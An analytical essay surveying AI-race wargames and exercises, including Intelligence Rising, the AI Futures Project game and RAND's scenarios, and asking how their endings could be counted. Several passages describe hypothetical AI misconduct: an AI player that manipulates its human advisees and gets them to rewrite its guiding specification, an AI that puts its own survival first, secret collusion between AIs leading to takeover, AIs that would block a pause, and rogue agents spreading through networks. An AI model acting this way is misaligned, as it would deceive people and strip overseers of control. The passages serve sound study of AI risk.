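Agreements did sometimes help. The facilitators associate good endings with early recognition of the problem, years of trust-building, and treaties with strong verification, and they mention "a handful of games" that left them optimistic. Cooperation usually required intervention from the top, such as a partnership with the state or nationalisation, so the games with the best prospects for a treaty were often those in which power was already more concentrated.

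Negotiations that began late usually failed to produce terms that both states could accept. Treaties that did emerge were vulnerable to American elections, and the facilitators found that games tended to end badly when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. This finding at least partly reflects the players' politics, since the amount of disruption depended on how they portrayed the new president, and the facilitators observe that even American players were not adept at switching between parties. Axios reported in March 2025 that Gruetzemacher still considered race conditions very sensitive to changes of power in Washington.

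Facilitators report that no team chose to delay deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns, even though they explicitly offered teams that choice in almost all games. Many players knew about AI risk, and in almost every game at least one team had championed safety.

Elsewhere, however, the facilitators write that pausing development before AGI or CAIS frequently led to better outcomes, so some players did stop. The two statements are compatible if those pauses came before any team had a finished system. A team that halts research early gives up an uncertain prospect, and its rivals may be willing to halt too. Players could accept that and still refuse to hold back RTAI that was ready to deploy, since doing so would give up a win, possibly on the last turn, and might hand it to another team.

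### One game from opening to ending

Gruetzemacher and three of the players published accounts of an Intelligence Rising game that he ran online for five people. Two played the United States, and the other three played China, Tencent and Alphabet. The details fit the study's entry for a remote game on 27 February 2021, run for a non-academic training course, but the accounts don't confirm the match. If it is the same game, it was one of the first six in the series.

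The player representing China had played before and planned from the start to appear cooperative and take advantage of the other players' goodwill. The player expected the others, who came from a training programme in AI safety, to be kind people who would want a happy ending even while playing hard-nosed politicians. China started with five points of cyber power and the United States with four, so China already had one point of the three-point lead that wins the game. Cyber power built in secret was also hard for other players to trace.

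The Americans spent six years of game time on a treaty, and negotiations continued despite a naval clash near Taiwan. In the final version, all four teams agreed to stop most research into new AI capabilities and concentrate on safety. The US would police Alphabet and China would police Tencent, with no independent arbiter. Companies outside the game had not signed, and the facilitator had them continue their research. An early draft required China to promise not to hack anyone and to give up a point of cyber power. The Chinese player left that line out of the next draft, and the American negotiator, short of time, signed without noticing.

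China's cyber power then came close to the margin needed to win. One of the American players told Alphabet that the government would ignore it if the company researched autonomous cyber weapons, which would have kept China from winning. Alphabet went further and openly researched human-level decision-making, a step towards AGI, reasoning that if anybody was going to build such a system, it should be the company with the most talent and the most safety research. Alphabet's player had wanted to do this in secret but didn't understand how secret actions worked. The American team had already used both its actions and did nothing to stop the company.

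China responded with a cyber and military attack on Alphabet, including its headquarters in California. Alphabet attempted AGI with its one remaining unit of talent and failed. The United States, under a newly elected populist president, tried to join a Chinese-led coalition for peaceful AI, but a dice roll determined that Congress would not agree. The United States then struck Chinese technology companies and cyber forces with nuclear weapons. China's cyber network was spread too widely to destroy, and it gave the coalition a decisive strategic advantage. China chose to develop CAIS, spent years validating its safety, passed a final roll on a ten-sided die and used the system to cement communist rule over the world.

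Judged by the two questions, this ending is unipolar, with no binding agreement among rivals. The coalition might complicate that, but nothing in the accounts suggests that its other members could overrule China.

The same game would also count towards at least four of the rows above, because it included an agreement to slow AI followed by a defection, an attack on the leader in AI research, the use of nuclear weapons and a decisive advantage in cyber power. Someone counting only signed treaties would record it as a diplomatic success despite the defection.

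The game could also easily have ended differently. If Congress had agreed, the United States would have joined a coalition under Chinese leadership, and the game might have closed with a binding agreement. If Alphabet's last roll had gone the other way, an American company would have had AGI in the middle of a war, with the AGI's safety still to be decided. If the roll of the ten-sided die had gone badly, China's dominance would have ended in catastrophe. The same decisions by the players could have led to an ending in a different row of the first section's table. A misunderstanding about secret actions also mattered, because Alphabet might not have provoked an attack if it had worked in secret.

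The game also complicates the claim that no team delayed deployment, because China spent years on validation before it fully deployed CAIS. Perhaps the facilitators didn't count this because China planned the checks from the start and wasn't reacting to an imminent concern, or perhaps the game isn't in the series. Either way, China was unusual in having already disabled its rivals, so it had little to lose by waiting. Teams in a close race had much more to lose, and their refusal to delay may have been due more to the closeness of the race than to the players' attitudes to risk.

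One of the American players drew a similar lesson about incentives. The player believed the rules allowed either one winner or a collective loss, and afterwards regretted not accepting a Chinese victory sooner, which they considered better than everyone losing. They also admitted setting that thought aside to keep the game competitive, and wanted a version with a cooperative way to win.

This game is probably not typical. Gruetzemacher called it the most interesting and entertaining he had run since Intelligence Rising moved online, and people are more likely to write up a nuclear war than a stalemate.

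### What the earlier games suggested

Avin and colleagues' 2020 paper, which draws on more than 30 events from before this series, also gives no count of endings. For the free-form games, they list topics that came up in at least one scenario, from international agreements and espionage to religion and social robots, and say that a single game would often touch on five or more. The list doesn't show how often each topic came up.

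The paper's lessons about behaviour come from the first, partly structured version of the game, which the designers had played only a few times. Cooperation on safety seemed robustly beneficial, and was often necessary for all players to get a good outcome. It was easier to establish when it began early, when players were inclined to help one another, or when they saw a common threat such as a major accident. In those conditions, rivals could sometimes excuse earlier espionage or sabotage. Several kinds of coalition, including those between governments, could "prove stable".

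This is a more hopeful account of cooperation than the later one, in which agreements to slow or share RTAI were rare and often broken. Part of the difference may be that the online version's winning conditions don't reward a treaty. But the early sample was small, and "can prove stable" could be true even if most coalitions fell apart.

The two papers agree on how players pursued technology. In almost all of the early games, players kept developing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare, even when the benefits were unclear and earlier advances had proved risky. The later paper reports that no team held back a finished system. This is probably the most consistent pattern in the Intelligence Rising record, although the same small group designed the games, ran them and reported the results.

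### The counts that nobody has published

Two other sources might have filled the gaps: a forthcoming evaluation by Lara Mani, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher of how well the role-play helps people explore possible AI futures, cited in the preprint, and surveys and interviews to measure the game's effect on players, described in the journal version. The evaluation doesn't appear to have been published, and even if it is, a study of what players learned might not record who won. Avin (2024) also mentions further papers on the game in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, but doesn't say they will count how games ended.

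The games played since 2023 with the policy tree would make a useful comparison. If agreements held more often when players had well-designed policies in front of them, some of the failures in the 43 games may have come from a shortage of ideas, which the facilitators noticed among government teams. There seem to be no published results from the later games, and no count of endings for any version of Intelligence Rising.

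## Endings in the AI Futures Project's exercise, where AI systems are a player

In the exercise from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, one player acts for the AI systems from the first round. This player sometimes has goals that conflict with everyone else's, and can win. In Intelligence Rising, no player has this role, and the facilitator narrates what an unsafe system does.

The organisers don't appear to have published a count of endings for this exercise either. They have described in a few sentences how games tend to go. Players have written about five individual games, but they give the endings of only three.

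### Roles, rounds and the opening position

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, a game takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people, though one player recalls a session of more than six hours. Players have represented the US President and a chief of staff, China, Europe, NATO, other American allies and the heads of AI companies. One player can represent the whole AI safety community. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, an AI researcher who played the AI, describes half-hour rounds. Each round covers a few months, compared with two years in Intelligence Rising.

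One participant wanted the game to respond accurately to creative strategies, but found that this depended on how many quick rulings the facilitator had time to make. An unusual plan may therefore fail because the facilitator had only two minutes to think about it.

The exercise starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* forecast. An American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any human. China has stolen the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and runs its own copy. Both sides are using the system to speed up their research. The AI Futures Project chose this point because it is the last one in the forecast that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. It thinks governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before then, but will consider extreme moves afterwards.

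This saves time, since players skip the years in which little would happen. It also removes some endings, because players can't prevent the theft or spend a decade of game time building trust between Washington and Beijing, which the facilitators of Intelligence Rising associated with their better endings.

### What the AI player does

Dice determine the AI's values at the start. In Adler's game, the AI would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it wasn't evil. It became more capable each round, including at training more powerful AI systems. In another version, the AI player drew goals from a distribution that included aligned goals (those its makers would want), misaligned goals and combinations of the two.

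After the draw, a misaligned AI still has to outplay the humans, who can test it, restrict it or stop building more powerful versions. The share of games that a misaligned AI wins is the chance of drawing such an AI multiplied by the chance that it then wins. For illustration, if 60% of draws are misaligned and those AIs win two-thirds of the time, they win 40% of all games. If the designers lowered the first figure to 20% and everybody played just as well, the share would fall to about 13%. None of the players' accounts gives the odds their facilitator used, so even a complete list of endings would be hard to interpret.

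Persuasion seems to be the AI player's most effective tool. A participant in two of the games found that, past a certain level of capability, everyone with strategic influence needed AI advisers. The AI player then used any conflict between the humans to advance its own goals. It could effectively take over the world this way early in the game, when the AI was very good at persuasion but not yet superhuman. The people it influenced could also rewrite the document that specifies how the AI should behave, so the AI could obey its instructions throughout and still end up with ones that reflected its own values.

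The AI player may not need to manipulate anyone to gain control. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, played in one of two games at The Curve, a November 2024 conference. In *AI 92 behind the curve*, he writes that all the human players will hand decisions to their AIs as long as those AIs seem helpful and aligned. He adds that any player who refuses loses to rivals who don't, unless everyone can agree to refuse.

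Adler points out that he isn't a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than a real one's, which should make AI victories too rare in the exercise. But the facilitator has to decide how persuasive the AI is, and the participant in the two games doubts that real systems will be as persuasive as those in the exercise. If that doubt is justified, this would make AI victories too common. Mowshowitz found that when abilities such as superhuman persuasion arrived had a large effect on the game, so the assumption about persuasion might matter more than a large difference in the players' skill.

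### When the AI side is more than one actor

An AI takeover ending can leave more than one AI in charge. In one game, AIs with different system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) often came into conflict. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres, which all had essentially the same prompt, started as about 20% of the world's AI population and at one stage made up slightly more than half. One participant estimated that the five largest AI factions controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The general public had advanced AI for part of the game, but this made little difference to the outcome.

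If a game ended with several AI factions able to check one another, power would be as divided as it is between rival states, though none of the rivals would be human. A record of AI takeovers should therefore include the number of AI actors left, because counting every takeover as a win for one actor would overstate how often a single actor dominates.

One of the two written endings of *AI 2027* shows how rivals can merge. According to a summary by the non-profit 80,000 Hours, the leading American AI secretly communicates with its Chinese counterpart. The two stoke the arms race and then arrange a peace treaty, under which both countries replace their systems with one that the AIs design together. This new system ends up in control of the world, and humanity eventually dies out. On the two questions in the first section, this ending counts as one where AI systems hold decisive power and a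 binding agreement is in place.

### How the late start and the division of computing power limit China

The opening position strongly favours the American side. Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes to *AI 2027* describe the division of computing power shortly before the game begins. OpenBrain, the fictional American leader, has twice as much as DeepCent, the fictional Chinese project. Other American companies together have five times as much as DeepCent, so the American companies have seven times as much in total.

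China's chips are also worse on average and of mixed types, which makes them harder to use together. With the stolen AI's help, the Chinese project learns within about a month to use its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans do, but it still has fewer of them.

DeepCent also has very little time to catch up. The game starts about nine months before superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything. That is three rounds if each round covers three months. In the forecast, China's computing power doubles in about a year, so it would grow from 1 unit to about 1.7 in nine months. OpenBrain starts with 2, so DeepCent would still be behind even if OpenBrain bought no more chips. Matching all the American companies would take almost three years, even if none of them bought more chips.

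A second theft would also be slow. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, OpenBrain responds to the first theft by closing many of the fast connections that lead out of its data centres, so thieves would need more than three months to copy the next model. If the game follows the forecast here, copying would take at least a third of the time left.

China can still try diplomacy, sabotage or war. In one game, conventional missile strikes destroyed many data centres and much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, even more valuable. If the world's stock of chips equalled one year of Taiwanese production, a month's output would add 8% to it. If strikes then destroyed three-quarters of the stock, the same output would add 33% to what was left. A side in last place that can't catch up by building might do better by destroying chips and then seizing the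 source of new ones. This could help explain why wars over Taiwan occur in these games.

The forecast also assumes one dominant American company, which the organisers have since questioned. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and describes a scenario in which OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind it. A game with that opening would give China more than one American company to bargain with. But a pause would require all three companies to stop, and each would have reason to worry about the other two. This opening might therefore make a single winner less likely without making an agreement easier to reach.

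### A cautious America and a cautious China

Two of the documented games began from mostly the same position but differed in one government's attitude. One participant played in both and reported that they ended in opposite ways.

In the first, the US government was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible. The pause succeeded, and the participant says the humans won easily.

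In the second game, "Optimal China", China was the worried and competent government, and considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality. This time the AIs won easily. The main AI sought power but had some ethical limits. The American companies missed the problem because they tested mostly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway.

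The participant attributes this to China having much less leverage than the United States, which had more computing power and more influence abroad. Even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support China's counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. Even if China were ahead in safety and put all its resources into closing the computing gap, it would have nothing to offer a leader that didn't care about the risk of takeover.

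What each side gets if talks fail matters most here. Without a deal, China will probably lose the race, and the United States will probably win it if the AI stays under control. As an invented example, suppose winning is worth 100 points to either country, an equal share under a deal 50, losing to the other country 10 and an AI takeover 0. If no takeover occurs, the United States wins six races in seven.

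| Chance that a race ends in AI takeover | Value of racing to the US | Value of racing to China | Value of an equal deal to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | 23 | 50 |
| 30% | 61 | 16 | 50 |
| 60% | 35 | 9 | 50 |

China prefers the deal in every row, even when it sees no danger from AI. The United States prefers the deal only when it puts the chance of takeover above about 43%. Of the two governments, therefore, only the American one can turn a refusal into an agreement by becoming more cautious.

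Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, accepts that China's situation was difficult but thinks the China player could have been bolder. He would like to try again with a China that pushes harder for an early deal. The invented numbers offer some support for this. With a 30% chance of takeover, the United States would reject an equal share worth 50 but accept a share worth 65. If China kept the other 35, it would still do much better than by racing. But an American share that large might amount to the dominance that this version of China considered unacceptable. China could instead make racing less attractive by threatening to attack data centres, but this would risk starting the war it wanted to avoid.

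The two results are suggestive but weak evidence. The AI player's goals were drawn at random, and the games may have differed in more than which government was cautious. If it made no difference which government was cautious and the AIs won half of all games by chance, a human win in the first game and an AI win in the second would still occur 25% of the time. The bargaining argument is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the goals one AI player happened to draw.

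The first game also depends on a large assumption, that the US government wants to slow AI development. Its scenario resembled *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy proposal by Kokotajlo and his colleagues in which the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown and superintelligence arrives in 2040. In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the proposal is a recommendation, not a prediction, and that it assumes the government follows its advice. The human win suggests that a pause might work if the US government wants one, but it doesn't show how likely the government is to want one.

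### A good ending that depended on a dice roll

At The Curve, Mowshowitz played OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as he thought Altman would really behave. When the US combined its AI companies into one project, a dice roll decided who would run it, and Altman lost. Mowshowitz played Elon Musk for the rest of the game. At one point his team tried to raise safety concerns with the President, but the President's player was busy with geopolitics and never responded.

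The game ended well because the first roll for the AI's values had produced systems that were moral almost by default. The players agreed on a pause near the end, but it was too loose to work, and Mowshowitz presumes the AIs would have prevented a strict one. He expects the game would have ended badly if the roll had produced misaligned AIs, which he considers far more likely in such a scenario. He also gives the players some of the credit, since the game could have gone wrong even with the good roll.

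This ending is hard to classify. If people had handed the important decisions to AIs that could have blocked a pause, AI systems probably held decisive power, even though they used it well. "AI takeover" seems a strange name for that, since the AIs didn't take power by force. But listing it as a human victory would hide that humans could no longer change course.

Mowshowitz doesn't say how the other game at the conference ended. He had also heard that one group with a background resembling national security had played, with a result that was "rather hopeful in key ways". Repeated results like this would be interesting, because such people are closer to the officials who would make these decisions. But this is a second-hand report of one game, with no details of who ended up in charge.

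The last of the five games is Adler's. In the June 2025 َaccount in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, he called it his afternoon as a rogue artificial intelligence. The version on the discussion site LessWrong stops just after the dice roll, so it gives an unfavourable starting point but no ending.

### How the organisers say games usually end

The AI Futures Project reports having run the exercise more than 30 times. More than a dozen of those games, with hundreds of different people, informed *AI 2027*. The number of games is consistent with the number of people, since 200 people would fill 14 full games of 14 players.

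According to the AI Futures Project, most games finish with superintelligence. In some games, the governments fail to act and power passes to the leading company. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others. Cyberattacks occur in every game, invasions of Taiwan in some, and a world war in a few. These phrases have the same weakness as the frequency words for Intelligence Rising, and most of them describe events on the way to an ending. A game that reaches superintelligence could still end with a company, a government or the AI itself in power.

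According to the notes for The Win-Win Podcast's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2025), the episode explains why so many of the wargames "end with one person taking over the world". This is the most direct public statement about single-actor endings in the exercise, but it is a podcast's description of an interview. "So many" could mean six games out of 30 or 20 out of 30, and it is unclear from the phrase whether the person was usually a president or the head of a company.

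The exercise makes such an ending easier to reach than Intelligence Rising does. Several players represent individual people, so an internal struggle can matter as much as the race between countries. In the cautious-China game, a power struggle broke out at an American company, and it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt. Kokotajlo described a similar real-world danger to Lawfare, saying that a chief executive with an army of perfectly obedient superintelligences might be able to control the US government from behind the scenes.

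One actor can therefore come to dominate even if the AI is obedient, because whoever gives it instructions may end up in charge of everything. If the AI doesn't follow instructions, it may take control itself. The initial dice roll partly determines which of these happens. To avoid both, players have to stop the race or keep several independent centres of power, and the nine-month start leaves them little time to do so.

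The two endings of *AI 2027* fit this pattern. One is the AI takeover described above. In the other, as 80,000 Hours recounts it, OpenBrain shuts down its misaligned system and builds a safer one, and the United States reaches a genuine peace with China, but a committee of ten executives and officials controls the safer system. *AI 2027* is a written story, not a game result, so its endings can't be included in a tally. They also don't independently support the games' results, because the games helped shape the forecast and now start from it.

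Kokotajlo's personal forecasts should also stay out of the tally. In September 2025 he told Luisa Rodriguez, in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he expected AI takeover and human extinction by default. He put the chance of a better future, with international coordination and democratic decisions about the values of powerful AIs, at roughly 25–30%. The many games he has watched may have influenced his forecasts, but 25–30% is not the share of games that ended well.

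### Five documented games out of more than thirty

The table gives the five games that players have described, leaving out the second-hand report.

| Game | What was distinctive | Reported ending | Who held decisive power | Whether an agreement held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Curve, first group | A lucky roll made the AIs moral almost by default | Good for humanity | Probably AI systems | A late pause, too loose to work |
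| The Curve, second group | The AI role went to another conference guest | Not reported | Unknown | Unknown |
| Adler's afternoon as the AI | The AI put its own survival before humanity's good | Not reported | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cautious United States | Washington led an international pause | Humans won | One or more human actors | Yes |
| Cautious China | Beijing feared both extinction and American dominance | AIs won | AI systems | None reported |

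The first game is the only standard one with a known ending, and that ending depended on a favourable roll. In the other two, the organisers had deliberately changed how one government behaved, and both reports come from the same person. These results therefore don't show that people generally do well in two games out of three.

Players also choose which games to write about. Suppose misaligned AIs won 15 of 30 games. If players wrote up one in five of those victories and one in 15 of the other games, the public would see three AI victories and one other ending, so AIs would appear to have won 75% of games instead of 50%. If players preferred to publish hopeful stories, the apparent share would be too low instead. Nobody knows which kind of game they are more likely to describe.

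Some players can't describe their games fully. The participant in the two cautious-government games withheld their own role and the names of the other players because the sessions followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Officials and company employees may be more reluctant to publish anything, so the public accounts probably come disproportionately from people who already write about AI risk.

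Even without any bias, three endings would leave the outcomes of most games unknown. If there had been exactly 30 games, including these three, misaligned AIs could have won between one and 28 of them.

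## Government and think-tank exercises that stop before an ending

RAND appears to have run more exercises on advanced AI than the AI Futures Project and the designers of Intelligence Rising combined, but its exercises add nothing to a count of endings. Games in its "Day After AGI" series last two hours and stop at a recommendation, so nobody works out what would have happened next.

Rich Girven, who works on the series, wrote in October 2025 that the team had run 52 games using nine scenarios. The games took more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 or 14 players per game if each lasted two hours. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of simulations in the "hundreds" on its web page. Girven describes the series' goal as "not prediction but preparedness", which helps explain why the games have no endings.

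### A committee with no opponent

In the standard version, the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and 10 to 16 players form the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the President in an emergency. An expert briefs them on the crisis. The players discuss what the United States should try to achieve, review options prepared by their fictional staffs, and recommend a course of action. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process.

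The designers write both turns in advance, so a committee that recommends sabotage in the first turn faces the same second turn as one that recommends talks. Nobody decides whether a recommended action would have worked. Nobody plays China either, so if the players propose a deal with Beijing, no one can accept it, break it or ask for better terms.

The scenarios also cover little time. They start 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world much like today's, and the second turn may come only a week after the first. A country ahead in AI would have almost no time to turn its lead into dominance, even if someone were adjudicating the moves.

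Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) write in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that they chose this format because they expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises. In their view, the technology's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with most of them in advance. RAND therefore wants to know what officials would need when a crisis came. A notetaker at each game records the issues central to the discussion, the capabilities the players wished they had and the plans they wanted to have ready. RAND organises its reports under the same headings, so readers learn what players worried about but not what each committee finally recommended.

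RAND could probably count the recommendations in the notes, and it intends to look for trends once it has run individual scenarios often enough. It would have to decide whether to count people or committees. If six committees of 12 people each split seven to five in favour of racing China to AGI, counting people would give 58% in favour, while counting committees would give 100%.

### What the scripts settle beforehand

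The table lists the main scenarios on which RAND has reported, with the parts of the story that players could not change.

| Scenario | Games | What the designers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China begins a crash programme to build AGI, and an American company then claims to have built it |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | AI agents that nobody controls spread through the world's computer networks |
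| Cyber Surprise | 6 | A Chinese AI system repairs software so quickly that the United States starts losing its access to Chinese networks |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | A virus designed with AI escapes and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons |
| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | 26 | Advanced AI disrupts the economy |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | China exploits American anger about AI and then attacks AI infrastructure |

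These rows add up to 59 games. RAND's report on loss of control covers 26 games, and its report on European games covers 17. Some games probably appear in more than one report, because the loss-of-control group includes Cyber Surprise games and Business and Civil Society games. The published material therefore covers between about 60 and 102 games. RAND doesn't appear to have said in how many of them the players chose to race, hold back a rival or seek a deal.

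RAND chose those 26 games because their scenarios let players discuss losing control of AI. The games ended before players found out whether the AI would have won, so the loss-of-control figure is not a count of AI takeovers.

China is a rival or an attacker in half of the rows, and in each case the designers made its decisions. In Two Moonshots, for example, the Chinese leadership has already committed $200 billion and set itself a 12-month deadline. The game can show how Americans respond to a China that races, but it provides no evidence about whether China would race.

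### Whether players wanted to race, sabotage or negotiate

Two Moonshots is closest in subject to the open-ended race games. In the first turn, the committee receives intelligence about the Chinese programme. In the second, a leading American AI company announces that it has reached AGI and asks for direct government support. The committee can't be sure that either the Chinese timetable or the company's claim is realistic.

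Predd and colleagues found that players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. The report doesn't give the number of players on each side. It says participants "often" advocated capital investment and looser energy regulations, which would help American companies go faster, but a player could support both and still want talks with China.

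Players also disagreed about how long the first country to build AGI would keep its lead. If the lead were permanent, coming second would be a disaster, and a president might accept a serious risk of conflict to avoid it. Taking that risk would gain very little if the second country could catch up within a year. Players who expected a lasting lead favoured more aggressive action, and acting in time would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Two Moonshots never reveals who was right, although the answer would largely determine whether the story ended with one dominant power.

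The American players also had the stronger position, because their side had a company that said it had already succeeded, while China had only a plan. RAND therefore tests the choices of the country that is probably ahead. This matters because in the AI Futures Project's exercise, a worried American government managed to arrange a pause, but a worried Chinese government did not. Even a complete count from these six games wouldn't show what Americans would recommend if they were losing.

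Cyber Surprise comes closer to that situation. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, the players learn that China has developed an AI system called LING MAO, which can find and repair software weaknesses. The United States begins to lose access to Chinese networks. Within a week, cyberattacks hit American factories, banks and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers severe disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points towards Beijing but doesn't prove its guilt, and the culprit might instead be an AI system that has escaped its operators' control or a third party exploiting the confusion.

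Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining American access before it was gone. Others suggested an intelligence operation to obtain the model. The newsletter gives no numbers for either group. If successful, sabotage could leave the United States ahead, while theft would leave both countries with the system. A last-turn theft in Intelligence Rising often has a similar effect, turning one side's victory into a joint finish.

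Several players described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it". A simple example, not taken from the exercise, shows how this can make people act before they know who attacked them. Suppose that an attempt to sabotage China's system has a 50% chance of success today. If China is guilty, success is worth 100 points and failure is worth nothing. If China is innocent, the attempt loses 60 points whether or not it succeeds. The Americans will learn next week who was responsible.

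If they will still have the same access next week, they should wait unless they are already certain, because they would then have the same chance of success and no risk of attacking the wrong country. But if the chance of success will fall to 10% by then, acting today is better whenever they are more than 60% sure that China is guilty. A rival's growing lead can therefore make sabotage attractive even to people who would much prefer to have proof.

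Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. In the first turn, nobody knows who did it, and Smith and colleagues report that the players' preferred responses depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they thought the United States and China would have to work together quickly to lock down networks. The government couldn't prepare to confront China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

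In the second turn, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and have begun to take over factories. In all four games, players said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted the US and Chinese governments to set up a private channel for such emergencies in advance. This result is the closest thing in RAND's reports to a rate of cooperation between rivals, but the script had just given the two countries a common enemy.

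The cooperation was also narrower than an agreement on the AI race. Players wanted help stopping one AI system, but they still asked for ways to deter other countries from exploiting the crisis. In every game, at least some players argued that the United States had to keep developing AI to defend itself against AI attacks. A government could easily work with China against the rogue agents while continuing to compete with it over the next generation of systems.

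Players looked for ways to attack the rogue AI, from isolating infected data centres to destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. The game stopped before anyone decided whether humanity survived, so in this report's terms it has neither an AI takeover ending nor a human recovery.

Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency show why recommendations from different scenarios shouldn't be pooled. The combined percentage would reflect how often RAND ran each scenario more than how Americans feel about China. If all six Cyber Surprise committees had favoured sabotage and all four Robot Insurgency committees had favoured cooperation, cooperation would have been the recommendation in 40% of the games. If RAND had run Robot Insurgency 12 times instead of four, with the same result each time,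 the figure would have been 67%.

The mix of players also matters. In the four Robot Insurgency games, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and 11 of those 17 played in the same game. The rest worked at RAND or other research organisations. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the list of options between games, so the four games were not exact repetitions. It plans to run the scenario again with specific changes, such as giving players a quick way to identify the attacker. Comparing the results could show what makes cooperation more likely, though the games would still stop at a recommendation.

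Viral Uplift is less informative about dominance. States do race in this scenario, but for biological weapons. RAND's report on it covers ten games with 119 participants, who gave the highest priority to better systems for detecting biological threats early. They debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, and at what point the United States should retaliate. The summary doesn't give the number of players who wanted to use force to stop rivals from getting biological weapons, or the number who preferred negotiation.

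In the Societal Warfare games, China runs an influence campaign that exploits fears about jobs and AI safety, and later turns to physical attacks. RAND's report on the games says players thought the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be too weak. It recommends export controls and closer coordination with allies, among other measures. Export controls could slow a rival's AI development, but the report treats them as part of a defence against attacks and doesn't present them as a way to win the race.

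### Companies that rival governments

The 26 Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society games took place between April 2025 and May 2026. The players came from the United States, Europe and Asia and included business and civil-society leaders, former officials and AI experts. RAND's report on economic and societal impacts says players "repeatedly" raised the concern that a few companies controlling transformative AI could resist oversight and capture political processes. RAND says warnings about mass job losses came up in nearly every game, but it doesn't say how often worries about corporate power did.

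Players of Intelligence Rising often resisted when the story seemed to be leading to a single dominant company, while the RAND players discussed corporate dominance as a serious danger. These reactions are compatible, because people can fear an outcome and still object when a facilitator makes it happen, especially if it would end their own chances of winning. The RAND players weren't trying to win, which may have made it easier for them to take corporate dominance seriously. But the danger they discussed may be rare even if it comes up in many conversations.

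These players also disliked both of the obvious approaches to China. Adopting AI faster could worsen unrest at home, and slowing down could mean losing economic and geopolitical ground. RAND reports that they found no easy answer. A forced vote between the two at the end of each game might have produced a neat percentage, but it would have hidden how reluctant players were to choose either.

Five of RAND's exercises also informed *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), which combines observations from the games with interviews and a review of earlier research. The report aims to develop a framework for what businesses and civil society can do about the risks of transformative AI, so it uses the games as a source of ideas rather than as results to count.

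### European cabinets and a game between states

European governments have used the same two-turn method in exercises about a crisis in which they aren't competing for first place. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials acted as cabinet members.

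The government in the story has funded and publicly backed a company whose model, FlowGPT, turns out to help criminals with cyberattacks. The cabinet has some leverage over the company until the second turn, when a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safety restrictions and that anyone can download. The cabinet then loses most of its leverage because shutting down FlowGPT would no longer keep the capability away from criminals.

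The designers decided that the technology spreads, which is one of the main things a race game would test. The officials discussed whether to share information about threats only with trusted allies or also with possible adversaries, but they had no race to win or abandon. The summary doesn't give the number who favoured each approach.

RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents a game that is much closer to the open-ended ones. The game is about how AGI would affect relations between states, and national leaders in it have to develop the technology and integrate it into their societies under economic, military and cultural pressure. A record of endings would probably be more useful for this game than for any other RAND exercise. In its summary, RAND promises lessons about how nations might behave but doesn't say which of them, if any, ended up dominant.

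### A Canadian workshop that started from the endings

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry met in Ottawa for a day-long exercise. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five possible situations in 2030, which the organisers had set out in a background paper before the meeting.

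They built the scenarios from three uncertainties: how quickly AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the front and how far apart they are. Two of the scenarios stop short of superintelligence. In one, progress stalls, and in the other, AI becomes powerful enough to make society vulnerable but mostly remains under its users' control. The other three resemble endings of a race:

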